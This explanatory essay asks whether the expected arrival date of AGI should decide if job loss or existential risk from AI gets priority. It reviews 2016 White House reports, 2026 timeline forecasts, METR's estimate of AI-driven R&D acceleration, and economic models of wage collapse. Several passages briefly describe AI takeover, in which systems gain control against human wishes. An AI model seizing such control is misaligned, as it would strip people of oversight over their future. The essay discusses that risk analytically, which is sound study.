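# Does the Date of AGI Decide Whether Job Loss or Existential Risk from AI Comes First?

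## What is the argument that a distant AGI puts jobs first?

Some people argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still decades away, society should help workers who lose their jobs to machines before it spends much on existential risk from AI. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and how much harm it could do.

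The clearest official use of that reasoning is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI and federal policy that the Obama White House published in October 2016. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Its reasons were mostly historical. Researchers had tried for decades to extend narrow systems, the kind that play a game or label a picture, into general ones, and had made little progress. Early forecasts had also been far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current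 policy".

It left job loss to others. A separate White House group was to study automation and the labour market by the end of the year, and its work came out on December 20 as the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The officials who signed the cover letter put both time scales into one sentence: machines as broadly intelligent as people were unlikely within 20 years, but machines would go on overtaking people at more and more tasks. (In October the equivalent letter had "very unlikely".)

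The December report cited estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The high figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who asked AI experts which whole occupations machines could take over. The low one came from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who looked at the separate tasks within each occupation and found few jobs that machines could do entirely. The White House economists themselves estimated that self-driving vehicles alone could eliminate or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, not counting any new jobs created. The officials wanted "aggressive policy action" for the people who lost out. They discussed the idea that AI might end the need for most human labour only in a separate text box, and called it speculative.

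Together, the two reports come close to making this argument, but neither group of officials ranked job loss above existential risk, and the October report is milder than its best-known line. In it, the National Science and Technology Council said the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligence proved justified, and it supported research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. A footnote also gives a range of expert opinion on when AGI will arrive, from 2030 to centuries away, which is much wider than "at least decades" suggests. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

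Andrew Ng considered job loss a more serious issue than evil AI. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said he expected advanced robots to take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He made the argument more fully at Stanford a year later, saying that AI might need hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, and that hype about evil AI was covering up the much more serious issue of job displacement (Lynch, 2017). Ng wanted the government to pay the unemployed to study.

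### What "first" means

An AI timeline is a forecast that assigns probabilities to the years in which AGI, or AI with comparable effects on the world, might arrive. Someone with a long timeline, which in 2016 meant expecting AGI to be at least a couple of decades away, may still see some chance of it arriving in the next few years.

"Job loss" can mean either displacement or technological unemployment. Displacement means that workers lose particular jobs to machines, whether or not they later find others. Technological unemployment is a large and lasting rise in the number of people who can't find paid work at all, because machines do it better or more cheaply. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky illustrates the difference with truck drivers in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. If AI took over the driving, Karnofsky thinks the three million Americans who lost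 their jobs would find other work, as people have through centuries of automation. He thinks only AI able to outperform them at essentially every economically valuable task could keep them unemployed permanently. The December 2016 figures on ordinary turnover are consistent with his view. Every three months about 6 percent of American jobs disappear as businesses shrink or close, and slightly more appear elsewhere.

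When people think of AI causing an existential catastrophe, they most often have in mind AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The council described this as leaving humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

That sounds a great deal worse than unemployment, and it is. But to say that one problem should come first is to make a claim about marginal value, the good that one more dollar or one more researcher would do, and the size of a problem is only part of that. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, usually split marginal value into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how large a share a one percent rise in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how big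 a percentage rise one more dollar amounts to, and so depends on how little others already spend. Multiply the three and the percentages cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose problem A is ten times as large as problem B but already gets a hundred times as much money, and a one percent rise in funding would solve the same share of either problem. An extra dollar is a hundred times larger as a percentage of B's funding than of A's, so it does ten times as much good when spent on B.

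That product doesn't include a date, so the date of AGI can affect priorities only by changing one of the factors. A catastrophe sixty years off may count for less, which would lower its scale. Researchers today may know too little about the systems involved to do anything useful, which would make the problem less tractable than it looks. Or later generations might spend so heavily on it that early money adds little. Someone who says only that AGI is far away hasn't specified which of these they mean.

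### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for jobs first runs like this:

1. AGI is far off.
2. Existential risk from AI comes only with AGI.
3. Serious job loss comes earlier, from weaker AI.
4. The later problem can wait.
5. Work on the two problems draws on the same money, people and political attention.

So job loss comes first now.

Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. If one does, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats the premises as independent, should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance.

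In 2016 the view that AGI was far off was close to standard. Many forecasts have moved closer since, though some people still expect a slow transition. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes the two Princeton writers as expecting transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Those are effects on the economy and society, which could lag well behind the technology, so even a reader who agrees with them has to decide whether the argument depends on when the technology arrives or when its effects do. Ng's version has a similar problem, because Ng was talking about when machines might become sentient, and a machine need not be conscious to be dangerous. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in November 2016, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About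 the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger comes from deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and that the result might be impossible to undo.

Existential risk depends less on AGI than the second premise implies. An AI that could design pathogens but couldn't run an office wouldn't meet the definition of AGI, yet in the wrong hands it might still cause a catastrophe.

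Whether serious job loss comes earlier depends on the kind of job loss. The claim is easy to grant for displacement, in which workers lose jobs in specific occupations and move into new roles. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* describes the usual sequence, in which displacement comes first, much as in past waves of automation but faster, and a massive restructuring of the economy comes later. The order is much less clear for technological unemployment, in which people become unemployable. Karnofsky imagines AI that can do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do but remains poor at some physical and social tasks. Such AI might bring an explosion in productivity, and maybe even human extinction, without making anyone unemployable. Displacement makes the third premise believable, while technological unemployment makes job loss sound comparable to extinction,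 so an advocate who switches from one to the other has not shown that technological unemployment would come first.

[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should begin "The trouble is that displacement makes the third premise believable".]

Whether existential risk can wait depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when AGI arrives. In a 2016 *Wired* interview, which MIRI quotes, Obama said that if general AI is three or five decades off, people should settle on benchmarks that would show it coming, and their children or grandchildren will "figure it out". That plan requires an early warning and a quick solution. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) expects that making smarter-than-human AI safe will take several decades. It therefore calls for more research immediately, even though its timelines are later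 than those AI scientists tend to give.

The 2016 reports show little sign that job loss and existential risk compete for resources. The council passed jobs to a separate working group, and wage insurance and retraining are funded from different budgets than research on controlling AI. Planners can also consider both at once. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists labour displacement and whether AI will remain controllable in the same table of uncertainties. Some competition probably exists, though, because a minister's time is harder to split.

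Even if existential risk can wait, the five premises also don't show that jobs are the best use of the effort in the meantime. In February 2024 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, reasoned from timing much as the White House council had. It judged existential risks "highly likely not within the next decade", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported. But it wanted the government to turn to commercial opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

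### Certainty and fairness

People who put jobs first often have other reasons as well, and the label "near-term" makes it hard to tell which reason they have in mind. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers on AI and society conflated four dimensions when they used "near-term" and "long-term": whether the work concerns today's systems or much more advanced ones, whether it concerns immediate impacts or much later ones, how certain the impacts are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, AI that already exists could entrench inequality for generations. The paper includes the October 2016 report among its examples of loose usage because the report treats long-term concerns and concerns about AGI as the same thing.

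The confusion can lead people to argue about the wrong question. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which 67.5 percent of respondents put it more than 25 years away. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the risk famous. But as Dafoe and Russell replied, Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was still worried. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable the problem was.

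The argument from certainty is that job loss is well understood and existential risk is speculation. It would apply just as well if AGI were five years away. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote an earlier version of Ng's Mars remark, in which nobody can "productively worry" about crowding on the planet because nobody has set foot there. That objection is about whether we can make progress on the problem, and it hardly depends on when AGI arrives.

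In 2016, AI was almost certain to displace some workers, but how many was uncertain. The two leading estimates differed by a factor of five, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a web summary of the December report, allowed that AI might have no large new effects on the economy. Greater certainty also doesn't settle which risk should come first, because a one percent chance of a loss a thousand times as great is, in expectation, ten times as bad as the certain loss.

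The argument from fairness is that job loss falls on people alive today, and hardest on those who can least afford it. In the December 2016 report, the president's economic advisers used Frey and Osborne's estimates to find that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. Someone who puts the worst off first has reason to work on job loss whatever the date of AGI. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) also starts from livelihoods and meaningful work.

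The date does matter if the concern is for people alive today. Hardly any of today's workers would live to see a catastrophe if AGI is eighty years off, but most would if it is ten years off, and the catastrophe would then hit the same people who are now losing their jobs.

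## How far off is AGI thought to be?

Well-known forecasters' best guesses for when AGI will arrive run from about 2027 to the 2040s, and few would now put it eighty years away. Some of the spread comes from forecasters defining AGI in different ways.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives one of the later dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. He forecasts "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had bad goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2038. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a one in ten chance that it arrives sooner and a one in ten chance that it arrives later or never.

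Ord's essay also gives a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within one year. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a somewhat higher bar than AGI. His most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to some point after 2050.

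He has since moved closer. On November 10, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

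In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, was 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). As an example of a long timeline, Ord cites that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | 80% range, or other odds |
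|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Around the end of 2027 or later | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | 2038 | 2029 to about 2126 |
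| Erdil, as of March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – |

AI researchers as a group are even vaguer. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The predicted time until then fell by about 30 percent between the two surveys, but the 80 percent ranges in the pooled answers still ran from years to centuries, according to the Forethought essay. Those answers are now three years old, and "every task" includes physical work, which most of the other forecasters leave out.

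### One forecast in numbers

A single year hides most of what these people believe. Ord also sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Together with his median and his range, that is enough to rebuild his forecast roughly, taking his round numbers at face value and counting from 2026:

| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 10% | 3.3% |
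| 2029–2031 | 10% | 5% |
| 2031–2038 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 2038–2126 | 40% | 0.5% |
| After 2126 | 10% | – |

The chance of AGI arriving in any given year is highest around 2030, though the numbers are too round to fix the peak exactly. The probability that it arrives by 2031 is only 20 percent, and this doesn't reach 50 percent until 2038, the median year, because much of the rest is spread thinly over the following century. The early tail, meaning the probability that AGI arrives in the next few years, is that first 20 percent.

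The chances through 2036 add up to about 41 percent, which leaves 59 percent for later. On these numbers, transformative AI is probably more than ten years away, but quite possibly less than five. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines arises because people can correctly describe different parts of the same forecast. People worried about extinction talk about the early years because so much would be at stake then, while more conservative people talk about the years that hold most of the probability.

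Kokotajlo's March forecast was similarly lopsided, with more of the probability in the next few years. Although 2028 was his most likely year for AGI, he thought there was only a 27 percent chance of it arriving by then. He gave 28 percent to the current American presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to everything later. He also gave a 10 percent chance to a wait of more than 25 years, which can't be inferred from his median of four years. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project pointed out that news articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median, and so had overstated how far its forecasts had slipped (Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the correction).

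Ord thinks everyone should hold a forecast about this broad, because well-informed people disagree and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that most of the others are badly wrong. Many of the people known for early or late dates also have broad forecasts. Those who follow the newest data most closely may deserve extra weight, but their forecasts haven't held steady. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for AI that beats top experts from 2031 to 2035. Then in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

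### How "long" got shorter

In a 2025 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out that even "long" timelines had become very short. As Ord summarizes her point in the Forethought essay, a short timeline before ChatGPT meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people who held one argued for starting work immediately because preparation might take that long. A long timeline meant no sign of AGI for the next 30 years, and perhaps no AGI this century. Now many staunch defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

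A researcher who expects AGI in fifteen years is now considered to have a long timeline, but that would have been a short one in 2016, when the White House council set superintelligence aside because it thought general AI was at least decades away. The council's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from experts having "long timelines" today, because the term now covers much shorter periods.

### Evidence that it is close

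The evidence that moved forecasters most in 2026 came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing researchers to learn how much AI was speeding up AI development. If AI is speeding it up, each improvement helps produce the next, and dates extrapolated from past progress will be too late.

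METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, according to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and said it wasn't confident.

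Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 times when every developer's models were counted instead of only Anthropic's.

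The AI Futures Project's November forecasts depend heavily on METR's figure. Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues therefore refitted the model and tried several simpler extrapolations. Most of these put the superhuman researcher in 2027, and the slowest put it in mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The group also couldn't confidently explain why its model had been so far off.

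OpenAI's latest models have also had meaningful design input from AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks there could be a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where one upgraded OpenAI model began answering long-standing questions one after another, and argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years.

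OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also reports how well the company's models predict text before any further training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model is better at guessing the next fragment of unseen text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

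That may be less dramatic than it looks. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a catch-up would not continue at the same speed. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI mostly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and automation only in part. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Two broader indexes of model capabilities show no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer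 outputs. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

### Evidence that it is further off

Ord suspects that writing code may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, spot important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and in his view AI systems had not demonstrated those abilities by mid-2026. AI may still be able to drive progress if it comes mostly from trying small tweaks and keeping whatever works, but if progress depends on rare creative ideas, such as the idea that intelligence is a kind of compression, models have yet to show that they can produce them.

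This is compatible with METR's findings. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A lab could double its pace with AI writing the code and people supplying the ideas, but getting a superhuman researcher in 2027 requires AI to supply the ideas as well.

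In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the popular extrapolations predict. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply. Even the AI Futures Project has doubts about measuring progress by task length. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

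Ord has a similar worry about benchmarks in general: AI keeps mastering them, and nobody can tell whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. He also expects growth in computing power to slow, because part of the early growth came from companies spending more and switching existing chip capacity to AI, which they can't keep doing indefinitely. Mathematics and coding improved quickly because a model can attempt a problem many times and check each answer. An AI learning to run a café at a profit would have to run many cafés, at a loss at first, to get similar feedback. And a system that was superintelligent in the data centre might still lack the experience that senior jobs require, like a brilliant new graduate. Ord guesses that this could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He gave these reasons in July, before METR's report, and even then he would not rule out transformative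 AI within nine months.

Recent forecasting records partly support those who expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75 percent. Eighteen months is a short test, and a forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right about AGI.

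### What a decision-maker can assume

"AGI is probably more than ten years away" is a defensible but contested reading of the first premise. Ord's figures imply about a 59 percent chance that AGI is that far off. If 59 percent replaces the 80 percent used earlier for illustration, and the other four premises stay at 80 percent, the chance that all five hold drops from about 33 percent to about 24 percent.

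The version of the claim that the White House council relied on, that AGI is decades away, is much harder to defend as a planning assumption. Ord gives it less than even odds, and even Erdil's median is now just under 20 years off. Decision-makers also can't assume that AGI won't arrive in the next five years. Ord is among the more cautious about early dates, and he still puts the chance of that at about one in five, so anyone who treats it as negligible needs an argument that he has missed.

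Counting on 2027 would be just as mistaken. Mowshowitz takes the possibility very seriously, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent and thinks a plan with no fallback for a later date is a bad one. Waiting for experts to agree won't help much either, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before AGI arrives.

The date also depends partly on what people decide. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI has proposed common limits that labs would not cross until they can monitor their models better. If governments or companies act on such proposals, AGI could arrive later because people worried about existential risk, and the delay would be a poor reason to have ignored their concerns.

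## Would mass unemployment come long before AI that could end humanity?

Mass unemployment probably wouldn't come long before AI that could end humanity, if mass unemployment means that a large part of the population can't find paid work for years. To cause that, AI would have to be good at almost everything an employer might pay those people to do, and AI that good could well be dangerous already. Lesser harms to workers, such as lower pay or fewer jobs for beginners, could come much earlier.

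### From truck drivers to scientists

When Karnofsky wrote, American unemployment was 5 to 6 percent, about the same as fifty years earlier, despite the automation in between. He therefore expects displaced truck drivers to find other work unless AI can beat them at nearly everything else they could do.

Karnofsky thinks people underestimate how much work low-skilled workers could still do. Some people will want a human carer. Robots may struggle with intricate work that suits human hands, and robot hardware seems to be improving more slowly than AI software. People could also interview neighbours for surveys, supply training data for the tasks AI is bad at, or work on the small, picturesque farms that a richer public might like to buy from. Such jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave more money to pay the people who do them. He thinks low-skilled workers would become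 unemployable only once AI and robots could do everything that, say, 10 percent of humans can do.

He compares that AI with his automated scientist, which might not need manual dexterity or charm, and finds it odd to expect the two to arrive decades apart. People who expect such a gap may be assuming that the same things will be hard for AI as for humans. He sees "a solid chance" that the automated scientist would come first.

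Karnofsky offers this as an intuition and admits that the usual order could be right. The truck driver example is the weakest part of his argument. The drivers would find work because other employers would still be hiring, but past automation is a poor guide to what happens if AI takes over many occupations within a few years. His hope that the remaining jobs would pay well also depends on how many people compete for them.

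### Definitions of AGI based on jobs

Many definitions of AGI are about jobs. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others define it as AI that could replace 99 percent of remote work, or as AI that would make half of all people unemployable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) requires AI that can perform every task humans can. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter on the long-run economics of AGI, requires only that computers could do all useful work if they had enough computing power.

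Under these definitions, a forecast of 2060 means that AI won't be able to make half of people unemployable before then. So anyone who accepts such a late date can't consistently warn that AI will soon leave most people without work.

Mass unemployment could still come before AGI. If AI counts as AGI only once it can make half of people unemployable, AI that made a fifth unemployable wouldn't qualify, but it would bring unemployment like that of the worst years of the 1930s.

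Mass unemployment could also come well after AGI, because employers don't replace people the moment they can. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives several reasons for the delay. Companies have to build and install the machines, the machines need practice to learn things nobody has written down, and customers have to trust them. The law also reserves some jobs, such as judge and company officer, for humans. He expects car makers and consultancies to switch to AI sooner than governments.

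*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), suggests a looser definition of AGI, which only has to do enough of the work for the economy to grow without limit. AGI in that sense could arrive while many human jobs remain.

### How machines can lower wages without taking every job

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine that takes over a task displaces whoever did it, but it can also raise the value of the remaining tasks if they are a bottleneck. For example, a clinic whose software does all the paperwork can see more patients only if it has more nurses, so nurses' pay may go up. New technology also creates new tasks, which in the past gave displaced workers other work to do.

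Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would protect workers forever. They divide work into much smaller pieces than those listed in a job description. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but people who do it rely on old abilities: deciding what they want, drafting a request, reading the answer, judging it and trying again. Once AI can do all the pieces, it can do any new job that combines them.

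Wages can collapse well before that point in their model. Suppose machines can do a share Φ of all tasks and only people can do the rest. Labour stays scarce as long as

capital ÷ labour > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

which means that there are fewer workers per human task than machines per automated task. As automation spreads, displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once the two sides are equal, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

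Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do about 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If the capital stock never grew, their formulas would put the tipping point at 82 percent of tasks. By then wages would have fallen by about 64 percent, even though only people could do the remaining 18 percent of tasks. In practice investors would build more machines, which would make labour scarcer again and push wages back up. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment moves faster.

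Some people reply that humans will always have work because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up least, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to write 100 contracts or hold 2 counselling sessions, while a person can write 1 contract or hold 1 session in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 50 contracts for every session it holds and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to do the counselling.

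Her pay, however, depends on the price of computing. An hour of her work saves half an hour of computing, so if computing costs $60 an hour, nobody would pay her more than $30 an hour. If the price of computing falls to $6, the most anyone would pay her is $3. She still has the comparative advantage in counselling, and hiring her still makes sense at some wage, but not one she can live on. If the legal minimum wage is higher than $3, or if training and supervising her costs more than her work is worth, she won't have a job.

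Korinek makes the same point about horses. They never lost their comparative advantage over humans, but the combustion engine still destroyed most of their economic value.

Restrepo shows that a ceiling of this kind would apply to everyone once AGI exists and computing power is abundant. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so computers end up able to do all of it. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only while they cost less than the computing power that could replace them.

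Labour's share of national income then shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human brains hardly grows. Restrepo puts a brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and cites an estimate that the economy's computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Yet he also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, he reasons, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and go on producing what they used to. That seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model wages collapse. The results differ partly because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with a lot of machinery and earn a premium because it is useless without them. Thompson and colleagues object on similar grounds that workers might not gain from moving from today's partial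 automation to full automation. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources.

Average pay can also fail to show that jobs are disappearing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) finds that close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

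### How early a collapse could come

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths, which differ in how quickly AI masters harder tasks and in whether it ever masters all of them.

| Scenario | What AI can automate | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
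| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, then slow progress | They collapse early and start growing again around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before AGI arrives, which supports the claim that serious harm to workers comes first. But in the aggressive scenario the gap is only about two years, which is hardly enough time to deal with job loss before starting on existential risk. Korinek and Suh also define AGI as AI that can do every task people can do. AI that could threaten humanity might not need to do all of them, so it could arrive during those two years or even before wages collapse.

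People who expect a longer gap can point out that weaker AI may do a lot of damage. Korinek and Suh give them some support. When the two economists add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. AGI never arrives in that scenario. (Letting AI automate research as well has the opposite effect and raises wages.)

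AI might also keep people from starting careers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment into double digits within a few years. That would be a serious harm, but not necessarily a lasting one. American unemployment reached double digits in 2009 and 2020, and came back down both times. Amodei also doesn't seem to expect a long wait for dangerous AI, since he called in September for the industry to slow down.

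Whole occupations could also disappear at once. Restrepo describes two ways of getting to AGI. If computing power is scarce, employers automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but the know-how is missing, employers adopt each new application as soon as it works, and pay for the people who did that task can drop suddenly. The drop is certain for workers when AI learns the last task their skills equip them for. This answers Karnofsky better than the truck driver example does, because it only requires AI to become good at many things faster than people can retrain, not to be good at everything.

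White-collar work may be automated before manual work. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground takes a machine a lot of computation, though people do it without thinking, while adding up a spreadsheet takes almost none. Laid-off office workers would then compete for jobs in care, construction and repairs, pushing down pay there. In a version of the model with different kinds of workers, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value.

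If this happens, unemployment comes earlier than Karnofsky expects, but danger also comes earlier. Scientists, programmers and AI researchers are white-collar workers, so an AI that could replace most office staff would be close to the AI that the AI Futures Project expects to automate all white-collar work, and not far from the automated scientist that worries Karnofsky.

### A long plateau just below AGI

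Mass unemployment would come long before AI that could end humanity if AI became good enough to replace a large part of the workforce and then improved little for decades. Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation comes closest to modelling this. In it, AI rapidly takes over cognitive jobs, say, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse because displaced workers outnumber the tasks left for them. Investment then catches up, labour becomes scarce again, and wages recover in about the ninth year. If AGI were forty years off, the jobs crisis could end three decades before it arrived.

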